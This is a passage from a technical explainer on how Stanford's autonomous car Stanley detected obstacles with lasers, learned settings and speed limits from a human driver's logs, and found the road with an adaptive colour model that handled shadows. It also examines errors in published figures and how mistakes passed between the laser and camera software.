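In a flat cell where the two readings agree perfectly, the measured difference is zero. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the chance that the true difference exceeds 15 cm is 0.3%, and the cell passes. At 10 cm the chance is 13%, and the software would mark an obstacle. At 20 cm it is 45%. Once the standard deviation passed about 7.7 cm, every cell would become an obstacle, even where the lasers had found no step. Greater uncertainty would therefore produce more phantom obstacles, which the test was meant to reduce.

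Glaser (2012), in *Learning in Reality*, a student paper that retells the Stanford article, prints the first inequality the other way round:

*p*(|*Z*₁ − *Z*₂| < *δ*) > *α*

Glaser presents this as a test for obstacles, but it would work even worse that way, because it would flag flat ground that the lasers had measured perfectly. It makes good sense as a test for drivable ground. The software would then accept a cell if there was more than a 5% chance that the true step was under 15 cm, and mark an obstacle only if there was at least a 95% chance that the step was higher, as in the worked example.

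Most likely, 0.05 was the chance of error the engineers were willing to accept, as in an ordinary significance test, and the printed formula should have 0.95 in its place. This reading fits both the purpose of the method and the large drop in phantom obstacles that the team reported, while the literal reading fits neither. Even so, 95% may not be the confidence that Stanley required in the race, since the article gives 0.05 only as an example and lists *α* among the values the team later tuned.

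### Why two measurements per cell are enough

Comparing every new reading with every earlier one in the same cell would take a lot of memory and time, with 68,000 readings arriving each second. Thrun and colleagues found that the software needed to store only two readings per cell.

Under the fixed rule the reason is easy to see. If any pair of readings differs by more than 15 cm, then the highest and lowest readings do too, so the software can forget everything in between. The probabilistic test adds the complication that old readings count for less. Each stored reading sets an upper and a lower limit on the heights that later readings can have without revealing an obstacle, and these limits widen as it ages. The software keeps the reading that sets the tightest upper limit and the one that sets the tightest lower limit. When a new reading arrives, one of these things happens:

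- It breaks a limit, so the software marks the cell as an obstacle.
- It sets a tighter limit than a stored reading, so it replaces that reading. A single new reading can replace both.
- It does neither, and the software discards it.

The article argues that this shortcut loses nothing, because a reading that sets a tighter limit than an older one will always do so. That is exactly true if the standard deviation grows linearly with time, since both limits then widen at the same rate. But under the square-root growth that the article itself describes, a fresh reading's limit widens faster at first, so an older, lower reading that the software has discarded could later have set the stricter limit. The test is then slightly too lenient, which can cause a missed obstacle but never an extra phantom. Over a second or two, the effect is probably small.

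Once the software marks a cell as an obstacle, it stops testing that cell, so even good later readings cannot correct a mistake. One bad pair could therefore leave a phantom obstacle on the map, which is a strong reason to demand a lot of evidence from each pair.

### Errors that the drift model leaves out

In the model, a pair of readings becomes less reliable only as the time between them grows. Distance should probably matter too, since the same pitch error moves a point two and a half times as far at 25 m as at 10 m, but the variance that Thrun and colleagues describe has no term for distance.

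It also has no term for delay. Stavens and Thrun name communication delays as a second source of pose error, alongside measurement noise. If a car is pitching at 20 degrees a second, matching a laser reading with a pose from 25 milliseconds earlier or later gives an error of half a degree, even if the pose estimate is perfect. Their later method therefore gave less weight to readings taken while the estimated pitch or roll was changing quickly. That method was designed to detect rough ground, where a few centimetres matter, and came too late for the race.

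Stanley's software time-stamped all its data to match readings with poses, but that works only if the stamp records when the laser took the reading. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2011), which draw on the Stanford team's material, attribute a problem at mile 22.34 of the race to laser data that arrived 500 milliseconds late. They list the hard drive and the Linux operating system as possible causes, each with a question mark. At 25 mph, the car travels 5.6 m in that time. If the software treated late readings as new, it would combine them with the wrong pose. It would also place too much confidence in them, because the test would treat them as half a second newer than they were.

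Even without delays, the test depended on the height threshold, the required confidence, and the amounts of noise in the measurements and in the drift, none of which the engineers could look up. The team had an algorithm choose these values from recordings of a human driver, and the phantom obstacles almost disappeared.

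## Learning the settings from a human driver's logs

To choose these values, the engineers needed recordings in which they already knew what was drivable. Marking recordings by hand would have been tedious, so they asked a person to drive Stanley and keep strictly to ground without obstacles while the computers logged the laser data. The driver's track then supplied the labels:

- Grid cells that the car had driven over counted as drivable.
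- Cells in two strips, one on each side of the track, counted as obstacles.
- Cells in the gap between the track and the strips counted as neither.

The engineers set the width of the gap by hand for each stretch of data, based on the average width of the road.

The "drivable" labels are very reliable, since the car had just crossed that ground, but most of the "obstacle" labels are wrong. Desert tracks often run across ground as flat as the track itself, and Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that most of the terrain in the strips was flat and drivable. The strips were still useful because they penalised an algorithm that never reported obstacles. With drivable examples alone, such an algorithm could have got a perfect score by raising the height threshold to several metres.

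The wrong labels do less damage than one might expect. The obstacle test uses only the heights of two readings and the time between them, so it treats a flat cell in a strip the same as a flat cell on the track. Whatever the settings, the detector will score badly on the flat parts of the strips unless it also reports many false obstacles on the road. It can improve its score only where the strips differ from the track because they contain banks, brush or rocks.

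### How the algorithm searched

The algorithm tuned the height threshold, the required confidence and the noise settings. It used coordinate ascent, a simple search that changes one setting at a time:

1. Start from a guess, run the detector over the logged data, and score the resulting map against the labels.
2. Change one setting by a fixed step, leave the others alone, and run the detector over the same data again.
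3. Keep the change if the score improves. Otherwise restore the old value.
4. Do the same with the next setting, and keep cycling through them.
5. When no change of that size helps, halve the step and continue.
6. Stop when the step becomes smaller than a preset minimum.

This was practical because Stanley's software could replay a recorded drive as if the data were arriving live. Here is an invented search over two settings, the height threshold and the typical drift error after a tenth of a second, with a step of 4 cm:

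| Height threshold | Drift error | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 4 cm | 55.0 | Starting point |
| 19 cm | 4 cm | 56.0 | Keep |
| 19 cm | 8 cm | 59.5 | Keep |
| 23 cm | 8 cm | 58.9 | Reject |
| 15 cm | 8 cm | 60.2 | Keep |
| 15 cm | 12 cm | 59.8 | Reject |
| 11 cm | 8 cm | 59.0 | Reject |

Raising the height threshold helps at first because it removes some phantom obstacles. Once the drift setting accounts for the pose error, the higher threshold only makes the detector miss real obstacles, so the search lowers it again. No 4 cm change now improves the score, so the search continues in 2 cm steps. It can still end at a combination that scores better than its neighbours but worse than some very different one, which is why Thrun and colleagues call the optimisation local.

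The engineers chose everything else by hand, including the comparison of pairs of heights and the assumption that the variance grows in proportion to time. The algorithm could not add a term for distance or detect that laser data sometimes arrived late. However, it learned only a handful of settings, and they apply to every cell in the same way. It therefore could not memorise that one particular bend in the desert is safe, as a large neural network might.

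The learned settings are harder to interpret than they look. For two readings taken *t* seconds apart, the probabilistic test marks an obstacle when the measured step exceeds roughly

*δ* + *k* √(*m* + *qt*)

Here *δ* is the height threshold, *m* is the variance from measurement noise, *q* is the variance that drift adds each second, and *k* depends on the required confidence (about 1.64 for 95%). If the algorithm doubles *k* and divides *m* and *q* by four, every decision and the score stay the same. The algorithm therefore cannot learn the confidence and the noise separately from the logs. A detector that nominally requires 95% confidence could behave identically to one that requires 99.95%, so an engineer could not treat the learned confidence level as a real probability without checking it some other way.

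The right height threshold depends on how large a rock the car's wheels and suspension can safely handle, and a driver who avoids all rocks provides little evidence about that. A newspaper story from San Jose, carried by the Sun Journal in October 2005, says the programmers decided that Stanley should drive over rocks up to six inches (about 15 cm) high. The team's technical paper in DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) also defines an obstacle as a rise of more than 15 cm, and adds that machine learning determined the specific functions for detecting one. Thrun and colleagues later list the height threshold among the tuned settings but do not give its final value, so it is unclear how far the algorithm changed it.

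### What the before-and-after figures measure

Thrun and colleagues tested the result on recordings that the algorithm had not used for tuning:

| Ground | Fixed rule | Probabilistic test with learned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Driven over, marked as obstacle | 12.6% | 0.002% |
| In the side strips, marked as obstacle | 22.6% | 22.0% |

Learning does not account for all of the very large fall in phantom obstacles between the columns, because the engineers also introduced the probabilistic test. The article does not report how that test performed with hand-set values, so readers cannot tell how much the tuning added. Newspaper and magazine accounts attributed the whole improvement to learning from a human.

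Nobody had marked which cells in the strips contained real obstacles, so the second row can't show whether the detector still found nearly all of them. Among 1,000 strip cells, the new detector might have stopped reporting 30 rocks and started reporting 24 harmless tufts of grass, and the total would still have fallen from 226 to 220.

The published figures suggest that some exchange of this kind happened. If the new detector produced as few phantoms on flat ground beside the road as on the road itself, then almost all of the 22.0% it marked must have been raised ground. A fixed rule that found the same raised ground, and also put phantoms on 12.6% of the remaining 78%, would have marked about 32% of the strips, but it marked only 22.6%. The totals fit any of three explanations. The fixed rule may have produced fewer phantoms beside the road than on it, the new settings may have detected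 low banks and brush that the fixed rule had missed, or the new settings may still have produced many phantoms away from the track.

Even a correct count of obstacles in the strips would be weak evidence about the road. The roadside has plenty of banks and bushes, which are large and give the lasers many chances to hit them, but the most dangerous obstacle for Stanley was a single low rock between the wheel tracks. The driven ground cannot supply examples of such rocks, because the driver was told to avoid obstacles. If a small rock did pass between the wheels, it would be labelled drivable, and the detector would be penalised for reporting it.

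To measure missed obstacles, the team would have needed recordings of real obstacles with known positions and heights. Engineers could have placed objects 10, 20 and 30 cm high on a test road, driven towards them at several speeds over smooth and bumpy ground, and noted how far away the detector first reported each one. They could then have calculated the share it never reported and the share it reported too late to avoid. The team already had some recordings of this kind. Its technical paper describes calibrating the sensors with obstacles of known dimensions, which people labelled by hand in the data, but it mentions using them only to correct the directions in which the sensors pointed.

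Thrun and colleagues' argument that the mislabelled flat ground does not interfere with the tuning holds only if the score gives the strips limited weight. Suppose the score counted correct cells. The learned detector gets practically every cell on the track right but only 22% of those in the strips. If the strips contained more than about 1.3 times as many cells as the track, a detector that marked the entire desert as an obstacle would score higher. The tuning clearly did not produce such a detector for Stanley, so the team must have balanced the two groups somehow, used narrow strips, or started the search close enough to a sensible answer. Anyone copying the method would need to know which, but the article gives no formula for the score.

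### Four versions of one number

The error rate after learning appears in print in at least four forms. The journal article gives 0.002%, which equals the newspapers' 1 in 50,000, although the Sun Journal's story, quoted in *Robo-Race Winner Got Smart*, counts "objects" instead of grid cells. *Say Hello to Stanley* calls the improvement four orders of magnitude, a fair rounding of the 6,300-fold reduction.

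The other two versions don't match. Zitnick's (2011) University of Washington lecture slides, *ORT (other random topics)*, give 0.02%. Thrun supplied those slides, so the figure might come from an earlier test, but a dropped zero seems more likely. The magazine's figure of 0.00002 percent appears to be a mistake with the percent sign.

| Printed rate | Equivalent | Reduction from 12.6% | Share of maps with a phantom, if each has 1,000 independent cells |
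|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 | 630-fold | 18% |
| 0.002% | 1 in 50,000 | 6,300-fold | 2% |
| 0.00002% | 1 in 5 million | 630,000-fold | 0.02% |

The last column shows why even the correct figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Stanley's cells were 30 cm squares, so 1,000 of them cover a piece of road about 4 m wide and 22 m long, roughly what the car had in front of it at any moment. The chance that at least one of them is a phantom is

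1 − (1 − 0.00002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

The 132-mile course contains about 9,700 such stretches of road, so Stanley would have met around 190 phantoms, or more than one a mile.

It did not, because the cells are not independent and phantoms come in clumps. If each clump held 100 cells, the same 0.002% would mean only about two clumps in the race. The same rate per cell could therefore describe a car that swerves every mile or one that swerves twice in seven hours. To get a rate per mile, the team would have had to count separate clumps large enough to affect steering.

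The rate before learning is just as hard to convert into incidents per mile. Mike Montemerlo said that Stanley drove into the bushes about every 20 miles. At 12.6%, those 20 miles would contain about 180,000 phantom cells, or 1,800 clumps of 100. The test recordings may have come from unusually bumpy ground, the car may have coped with nearly all of its phantoms, or Montemerlo may have been describing a later version of the software. If learning had reduced incidents as much as it reduced phantom cells, Stanley would have gone about 126,000 miles between them. But during a 132-mile race, it swerved for an obstacle that was not there.

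The size of the test set also matters, but the article does not give it. If the track was 2 m wide, a rate of 1 in 50,000 could come from a single phantom cell in about 1.4 miles of driving, one clump of 100 such cells in 140 miles, or many clumps in a much longer recording. The longest recording would be far stronger evidence than the other two.

### Learning how fast to drive

The team also used human driving to decide how much Stanley should slow down on rough ground. An accelerometer measured the car's vertical shaking, and a filter removed gravity and ordinary vibration. The engineers found that, over the same ground, the remaining shock was roughly proportional to speed. If a bump exceeded the maximum allowed shock, the software could therefore calculate a speed at which similar ground would just meet the limit:

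new speed limit = current speed × (maximum allowed shock ÷ measured shock)

At 30 mph, a shock one and a half times the maximum would lower the limit to 20 mph. The limit then rose linearly with distance travelled until the car hit another bump or returned to its planned speed.

This rule has two settings, the maximum shock and the rate of recovery. The team recorded a human driver's speed over rugged terrain and chose the values that made Stanley's speed most closely match the driver's. Zitnick's slides label the human speed curve "Sebastian", so the driver was presumably Thrun. On Daggett Ridge, a mountainous part of the 2004 course, the driver and the software slowed down in much the same places. Stanley braked much more sharply than the driver because the engineers wanted to protect the car from further impacts.

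Human driving is a better guide for setting speed than it was for detecting obstacles. The log records the driver's speed at every point on the road, so settings that make the car too fast are as easy to spot as settings that make it too slow. But a person can see a rut and brake before reaching it, whereas Stanley slowed down only after hitting it. The learned settings therefore reproduced the driver's typical speeds but could not make Stanley brake in advance. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gave no protection from an isolated rut, although it worked well where ruts came in groups.

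### What a careful driver does not record

In the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, discovered one danger of learning from a human driver. According to *Say Hello to Stanley*, he trained a vehicle by driving it on roads with grass beside them. It then drove itself well at 55 mph until it reached a bridge, where it swerved dangerously. After weeks of analysis, Pomerleau found that the software had been steering largely by the vehicle's distance from the grass. Stanley's obstacle detector could not have made this mistake, because its few settings could not represent grass, but its logs also covered only what a careful person chose to do.

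Such a driver seldom brakes hard or swerves, which is when a car pitches and rolls most quickly and its pose estimate is likely to be worst. Stanley braked more sharply than the person did, so settings tuned on the person's smoother driving may have allowed for too little pose error when Stanley drove itself.

Adding recordings of Stanley driving itself would have helped only partly. The car would tend to steer around a phantom obstacle, so it would never drive over that ground and label it "drivable". The worst phantoms would therefore be missing from the statistics. A human driver goes straight through them, which is an advantage of the team's method. The team could also have asked the driver to brake and swerve on purpose on ground known to be clear.

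Recent research on off-road driving still uses drivers' tracks as labels, but handles the rest of the ground differently. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes its obstacle labels from high-confidence lidar detections and groups the unlabelled ground by similarity, which avoids treating a flat roadside as an obstacle. However, the lidar provides confident labels only for obstacles it detects well, so the low or thin objects it misses may never become training examples.

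Another approach is to leave the rest of the ground unlabelled. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) trains a route planner on overhead data and 1,130 km of GPS tracks from 299 areas. It treats ground that nobody drove over as "unknown rather than lethal", using positive-unlabelled learning, which needs confirmed examples of only one class. Such methods often assume that the confirmed examples are a random sample of their class, but drivers' tracks are not, because people choose the easiest ground. In field trials, a wheeled robot's routes came within 5.5% of the length of a human's. That is a good result for route planning, but route length is a poor measure of missed obstacles.

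A driver's track also shows only that the ground was passable at the speed and angle the driver used. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) criticises most existing methods for giving each place a single difficulty value, regardless of how the vehicle is moving. Stanley's labels had the same limitation, so a cell that the driver crossed at 10 mph counted as drivable at 35 mph, and the car relied on its separate speed rule to compensate.

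An algorithm can also learn from where drivers chose not to go. Triest and Shaban (2026), in *TravSUITE*, use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for terrain costs that would make the driver's route the best one available. If the driver took a long way round a patch of ground, the patch probably has a high cost. Their system also learns to fill in the unmeasured parts of its map, which Stanley treated as drivable, and they found that both kinds of learning significantly improved its path planning. But avoiding a patch of ground is informative only if the driver would otherwise have had a reason to cross it. If every sensible route stays well away from the edge of a cliff, the drivers' routes are consistent with either a high or a low cost for the edge.

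## How Stanley's camera found the road and treated shadows

Stanley's camera software also learned from examples, but its examples came from the lasers. The team tuned the obstacle detector before the race and then left its settings alone, but fixed settings would not have worked for the camera, because a road's appearance changes with its surface, the light and the dust on the lens. Thrun and colleagues therefore had the software keep relearning the road's colour from the ground just ahead as the car drove.

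The examples came from the patch of clear ground in the laser map, usually 10 to 20 m ahead. The camera sat in a known position on the roof, so the software could use simple geometry to find the pixels that showed this patch. It treated all of them as road, including any that the laser map had wrongly marked as clear.

### The colour model

A pixel's colour is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so each pixel can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. The pixels of a dirt road form a cloud of these points. A Gaussian describes the cloud by its mean colour *μ* and its covariance Σ, which measures how widely the colours spread and how the three channels vary together. A mixture of several Gaussians can describe a road with pale gravel and darker ruts. For each Gaussian, the software also stored the number *m* of pixels used to fit it.

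With each new image, the software updated its stored Gaussians like this:

1. Sort the patch's pixels into a few new Gaussians. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe doing this with k-means, which assigns each pixel to the nearest mean colour. Thrun and colleagues describe a related method, expectation maximisation, which lets a pixel belong partly to several clouds.
2. For each new Gaussian *j*, find the closest stored Gaussian *i*, using the distance *d* = (*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ)ᵀ(Σᵢ + Σⱼ)⁻¹(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ). This is the squared difference between the mean colours, relative to the spread of the two clouds.
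3. If *d* is within a set limit, merge the two. The new mean is (*m*ᵢ*μ*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ*μ*ⱼ) ÷ (*m*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ), the covariances combine with the same weights, and the counts add up.
4. If *d* is over the limit, store the new Gaussian separately. If there is no free slot, discard the stored Gaussian with the smallest count.
5. Multiply every count by a fixed factor below 1, so that old images gradually lose influence.

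Suppose the stored road colour is (170, 140, 110), with a count of 4,000, and the next image adds 1,000 pixels with a mean of (164, 136, 108). The merged mean is (168.8, 139.2, 109.6), a fifth of the way towards the new colour. If the factor in step 5 is 0.8, the count drops from 5,000 back to 4,000, so the next image will also have a weight of one fifth. Without that step, the count would keep growing, and after 100 images, or about eight seconds of driving, each new image would have a weight of only 1%. The model would then hardly respond to changes in the light.

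The published formula for merging two clouds only averages their widths, but when the clouds have different means, the combined cloud is wider than that average. The model is therefore slightly too narrow while the road's colour is drifting, so the software rejects some good road.

The software then marked every other pixel in the image as road if its colour was close to at least one of the stored Gaussians. It kept only the regions connected to the laser patch, since a distant hillside can have the same colour as the road. Finally, it projected the result onto an overhead map like the one from the lasers.

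Thrun and colleagues show the model adapting from pavement to grass in less than a second during the qualifying event, while still marking hay bales as obstacles. But until the patch reached the grass, the software marked the grass as not drivable, even though Stanley could drive on it. Partly because of mistakes like this, the team used the camera map only to limit speed.

### The shadow rule

Shade causes trouble for a camera before software processes the image. Bob Davies of Intel and Rainer Lienhart of the University of Augsburg, who developed an alternative camera program for Stanley, explain why in *Using CART to Segment Road Images* (2005). A camera sensor covers a limited range of brightness, and its automatic exposure adapts to the sunlit or shaded part of the picture, whichever is larger. Shaded ground therefore comes out nearly black, with little detail, when most of the scene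 is sunlit, and sunlit ground comes out white when most of the scene is shaded.

Shaded ground also changes colour. Álvarez and López (2011) explain in *Road Detection Based on Illuminant Invariance* that sunlit ground receives light from both the sun and the sky, but ground in full shadow receives only skylight. In the desert that light is usually blue.

Stanley's shadow rule used both effects. According to Dahlkamp and colleagues, the software classed a pixel as shadow and left it out if its brightness was below a threshold and its blue value was higher than both its red and green values. The engineers wrote this rule and set the threshold by hand.

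In the invented examples below, the road model has a mean of (170, 140, 110) and a standard deviation of 12 in each channel. The minimum brightness is an average of 80 across the three channels. A pixel counts as road if it is within three standard deviations of the mean.

| What the pixel shows | Red, green, blue | Distance from road colour (standard deviations) | Shadow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
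| Sunlit road | 180, 148, 115 | 1.1 | Not shadow |
| Sunlit brown rock | 165, 138, 112 | 0.5 | Not shadow |
| Green bush | 110, 120, 80 | 5.8 | Not shadow |
| Dark rock in the sun | 70, 58, 48 | 12.0 | Not shadow |
| Road shaded from the sun, under blue sky | 45, 48, 55 | 13.7 | Shadow |
| Shaded road beside a sunlit cliff | 60, 52, 45 | 12.9 | Not shadow |
| Dark blue barrel | 30, 35, 60 | 15.2 | Shadow |

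Davies and Lienhart's program, which used only a brightness threshold, would have classed the dark rock as shadow. The blue test prevents that error. But the two-part rule can still miss a shadow when brown light reflected from a cliff makes shaded road look too warm, and it can mistake a dark blue object in full sun for shadow.

The fixed minimum is also weak because it applies to the image after the camera has adjusted its exposure. As Stanley drives into a shaded canyon, the camera brightens the image, so the same shaded dirt may rise above the minimum even though the light falling on it has not changed.

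The engineers knew the rule was crude and accepted "occasional problems" when a long shadow crossed the road. On race day they switched off shadow removal and sky removal. They also used the simplest colour model, a single Gaussian, because it was predictable and fast.

Sky removal used a horizon-finding method from research on small aircraft, then searched for any remaining sky. Switching it off probably did little harm, because a blue sky is a very different colour from a dirt road and a pixel above the horizon matches no point on flat ground.

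This history contradicts the claim in *Say Hello to Stanley* that the car started to ignore shadows after learning from a human driver. The laser obstacle test, which does not use colour, was tuned using the driver's logs. A hand-set threshold in a different program handled shadows, and it was not running when Stanley won. "Ignore" is still a fair word for what that threshold did to shaded pixels. An engineer may have told a reporter that the camera software ignored shadows, and the reporter may have mistakenly attributed this to the learning.

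### What a shadow across the road would do

Suppose a rock face casts a shadow across the whole road 30 m ahead, and the laser patch is in full sun. With the shadow rule on, the software leaves out the dark band. With the rule off, it rejects the band because shaded road in the table is further from the sunlit road colour than a bush is. Either way, the sunlit road beyond the band no longer connects to the patch, so the software rejects that too. The camera map ends at the shadow, and Stanley slows down as if it could not find any more road.

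Krajník, Blažíček and Santos note in *Visual Road Following Using Intrinsic Images* that even one narrow shadow splits a surface into two segments. But if the shadow doesn't reach the far edge of the road, the remaining sunlit strip can keep the two parts connected.

The shadow rule matters more once the laser patch itself enters the shade. If the patch is fully shaded, the rule leaves the software no pixels to learn from. Davies and Lienhart's program skipped such images, on the assumption that "only the laser can see in shadow". They argued that this did little harm because most shadows occur in mountains, where a car has to drive slowly anyway.

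With the rule off, the software learns the colour of the shaded road instead and can follow it through the shade, so switching the rule off probably helped in a long shaded canyon. But with only one Gaussian, the software has to replace the sunlit colour with the shaded one. When the car approaches the end of the shade, the bright road ahead doesn't match the stored colour until the patch reaches it. A larger mixture could have stored both colours, so the simple race-day model was less able to handle alternating sun and shade.

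A half-shaded patch is potentially worse. If the single Gaussian is fitted to equal numbers of the sunlit and shaded road pixels in the table, it widens to cover both colours and much of the range between them. The green bush is then only 1.8 standard deviations from the model, instead of 5.8, so it counts as road. At 25 mph, a shadow covering 5 m of road would overlap the patch for about 1.3 seconds. During that time the software could miss an obstacle that it would detect in steady light, although this would affect only Stanley's speed.

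The car can also cast a shadow into its own patch. Stanley stood roughly 2 m high with its roof rack, so its shadow would reach the near edge of a patch 10 m ahead if the sun was behind it and lower than about 11 degrees. In the Mojave in October, the sun is that low for roughly the first hour after sunrise, and the race started at about sunrise.

### Later ways of dealing with shade

One alternative is to compare colours in a way that shade does not affect. Álvarez and López take the logarithm of two ratios for each pixel, red to green and blue to green. When a surface passes from sun into shade, these two values should move along a straight line whose direction depends on the camera, not the surface. Each pixel's position at right angles to that line is therefore a single number that stays about the same in sun and shade.

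The method assumes matt surfaces, sensors that each respond to a narrow band of colour, and light with a spectrum like that of a glowing hot object. Real roads and cameras fit these assumptions only roughly. Even so, Krajník and colleagues tested a similar method on more than 1,000 images from a park in Prague, and it identified the path correctly in 99.4% of them. It processed about seven images a second on a 2 GHz processor, whereas Stanley's camera supplied about 12.

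This probably would not have solved Stanley's problem. If exposure has reduced a shaded pixel to values such as (4, 4, 5), changing green by one unit changes the ratios by about a fifth, so the result is mostly noise. The ratios also cancel overall brightness, which makes a dark brown rock harder to distinguish from a pale brown road.

Hand-written shadow rules were still used after Stanley. *Robust detection of shady and highlighted roads for monocular camera based navigation* (Petyovský, Mikšík and colleagues, 2011) describes another road finder that learns its colour models as it drives, with "a few rules" for dark shadows and overexposed highlights. Álvarez and López wrote in 2011 that shadows were still a problem for mixtures of Gaussians.

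### How well the camera found the road

The Stanford team compared the mixture of Gaussians with a method that learned to separate road from non-road, using boosting, which combines many very simple rules into one classifier. Thrun and colleagues report how much of the drivable ground each method found in test recordings from the 2004 course:

| Distance | Flat roads, mixture | Flat roads, boosting | Mountain roads, mixture | Mountain roads, boosting |
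|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 90.5% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 80.4% |
| 20–35 m | 91.2% | 95.9% | 86.7% | 76.8% |
| 35–50 m | 88.0% | 94.6% | 80.1% | 70.8% |
| Over 50 m | 69.4% | 87.1% | 54.9% | 52.7% |
| False positives, all distances | 3.7% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

Boosting found more road than the mixture at every distance on flat ground, but less at every distance in the mountains. The team chose the mixture because it did not need examples of non-drivable ground, which are hard to find on an open lake bed.

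Unrecognised road only slows the car, so the bottom row matters more for safety. If "positive" means drivable there, as it seems to, the mixture wrongly accepted about five times as much mountain ground as boosting did. The table does not separate sunlit from shaded road, so we can't tell from it how much the shadow rule helped.

Davies and Lienhart's own program used a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no tests on a pixel's colour). They tested it on 1,000 hand-labelled images from 47.5 minutes of desert video. The laser patch alone covered 59% of the road pixels, and the decision tree raised this to 73%. Because distant road takes up few pixels, they estimate that ten extra percentage points often more than double the length of visible road. About 12% of the pixels the program marked as road were not road, and more than half of those errors came from the laser patch.

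The labels for these images marked the car's own shadow separately, so they could have been used to test the effect of shade directly. However, the published scores combine the shadow with the rest of the road.

Their program could also detect when its classifications were unreliable. If it classed too much of the laser patch as non-road, or too much of its non-road sample as road, it returned an empty map. The car would slow down if it had no recent usable map. The mixture of Gaussians had no non-road sample, so it could not have used the second check.

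During the race, Stanley's camera software detected H1ghlander, one of Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles, at 40 m, about twice the range of the lasers, but H1ghlander was a Hummer on open desert, which is easy to detect. The team also reported that Stanley avoided 180 of 181 test obstacles on a 200-mile run. This is a good result for the whole car, but it doesn't show how well the camera worked, because Stanley steered by its lasers. Thrun and colleagues mention a 200-mile run on a repeating test course. If that was the same run, Stanley may have passed the same few objects many times.

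Dahlkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the camera method could not detect a brown object on a brown road. In the invented example, the brown rock is closer to the average road colour than the sunlit road pixel is, so no colour threshold could reject the rock and still accept the pixel as road. Stanley could therefore approach such a rock at 35 mph and detect it only with its lasers, at about 22 m. If it could brake at half the acceleration of gravity on dirt, it would need about 25 m to stop, so it would have to steer around the rock.

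## How a rule-based detector and a learned classifier affect each other's errors

The camera software could miss a rock the colour of the road even if the lasers made no mistake. Other errors could pass from one program to the other, because the rule-based laser detector selected the pixels from which the colour model learned. The table gives four situations, assuming the race-day software, which had a single Gaussian and no shadow rule.

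| Situation | Laser map | Colour model | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow across part of the training patch | Correctly shows clear ground | Widens to cover both sun and shade, so it may accept a bush further on | May stay at 35 mph when it should slow to 25 |
| Shadow across the road 30 m ahead | Has no readings there yet | Rejects the shaded road and everything beyond it | Slows to 25 mph unnecessarily |
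| Low rock inside the patch that the lasers missed | Wrongly shows clear ground | Learns the rock's pixels as road | Drives at the rock, and may not slow for similar rocks ahead |
| Road-coloured rock 30 m ahead | Shows nothing until about 22 m | Accepts the rock as road | May reach the laser range at 35 mph, then has to swerve |

When a shadow crosses the patch, the colour model gets worse even though the lasers correctly label the shaded dirt as drivable. Engineers who checked only whether the labels were correct would miss this problem.

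The shadow further ahead delays Stanley very little. Driving 100 m at 25 mph takes about 2.6 seconds longer than at 35 mph, so it would have taken about 250 such delays to erase Stanley's 11-minute lead over Sandstorm.

The missed rock is more complicated. Its effect on the colour model depends on how much of the patch it fills. The dark rock in the earlier colour example was 12 standard deviations from the road's colour. If it fills 5% of the patch's pixels, a Gaussian fitted to that image stretches towards it, and the distance drops to about 4. At 10% the distance is 2.9, and the rock counts as road. In fact, if a share *w* of the pixels has some other colour, the average of those pixels can never be more than

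√((1 − *w*) ÷ *w*)

standard deviations from the fitted Gaussian, however unusual the colour is. For a tenth of the patch, that limit is exactly 3.

A single low rock would probably fill only a few per cent of the patch, and the colours stored from earlier images would reduce its effect further. A long bank or a line of brush that the lasers missed could fill much more. Small objects affect a mixture of several Gaussians more, since it could store the rock's colour as a separate kind of road after one image. So the simple race-day model, despite its trouble with shadows, was probably less affected by a stray rock.

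In the earlier laser example, the probabilistic test missed a 25 cm rock at 25 m and detected it at 10 m, the near edge of the training patch. Such a rock could therefore be used as an example of road for as long as it was in the patch, about ten camera images at 25 mph, and be marked as an obstacle on the laser map only as it left. The later detection would not remove the rock's colour from the model.

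Phantom obstacles do less harm to the colour model. The software trained the model only on a patch in which every cell was marked drivable, so a phantom could reduce the ground available for training but could not add a wrong colour to the model.

### Why the camera controlled only the speed

Thrun and colleagues did not use the camera map for steering because colour often changes on flat ground. The camera software could therefore slow Stanley down but could not remove an obstacle from the laser map.

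The benefit of this design depends on stopping distance. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of

*v*² ÷ 2*a*

Braking at half the acceleration of gravity, as assumed earlier, Stanley would stop in about 13 m from 25 mph and 25 m from 35 mph. With a laser range of 22 m, it would have 9 m to spare at 25 mph, but at 35 mph it would need 3 m more than it had and would hit the obstacle at about 12 mph. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes took effect would raise the impact speed to 17 mph.

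If the camera software wrongly rejects good road, Stanley loses a few seconds. Mistaking an obstacle for road is more serious because it removes the safety margin, although Stanley still has the lasers to detect the obstacle.

The same arithmetic explains why the software looked for 40 m of clear road. Suppose Stanley is driving at 35 mph when the camera map shows an obstacle 40 m ahead. Slowing to 25 mph at half a g takes about 12 m, so the car reaches the lower speed 28 m from the obstacle, before the lasers can detect it. If the software had required only 30 m, Stanley would still have been slowing down when the obstacle came within laser range.

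In practice, Stanley mostly swerved around obstacles. The path planner compared sideways shifts, from gentle "nudges" for following the road to "swerves", the fastest shifts the car could make without sliding. A swerve also included some braking, because a slower car can turn more sharply. At an assumed sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², moving over 2 m takes about 1.2 seconds, or 18 m of travel at 35 mph. Stanley could therefore swerve around a rock that it detected too late to stop for.

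This works only if there is room beside the rock. DARPA's corridor narrowed to 3 m in places, which left a car about 2 m wide with only a metre of spare space. It also works only if the laser map is right about the ground beside the rock.

Stanley also kept to the middle of the road, a protection that did not require it to detect obstacles. Rocks, brush and fence posts are mostly at the sides of desert roads, and Thrun and colleagues found that keeping to the middle avoided the vast majority of them. But the software located the middle by searching the laser map for the road's edges. Steering, road-centring and the camera's training examples all depended on this map, so a mistake in it could weaken several protections at once.

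### How often two detectors miss the same obstacle

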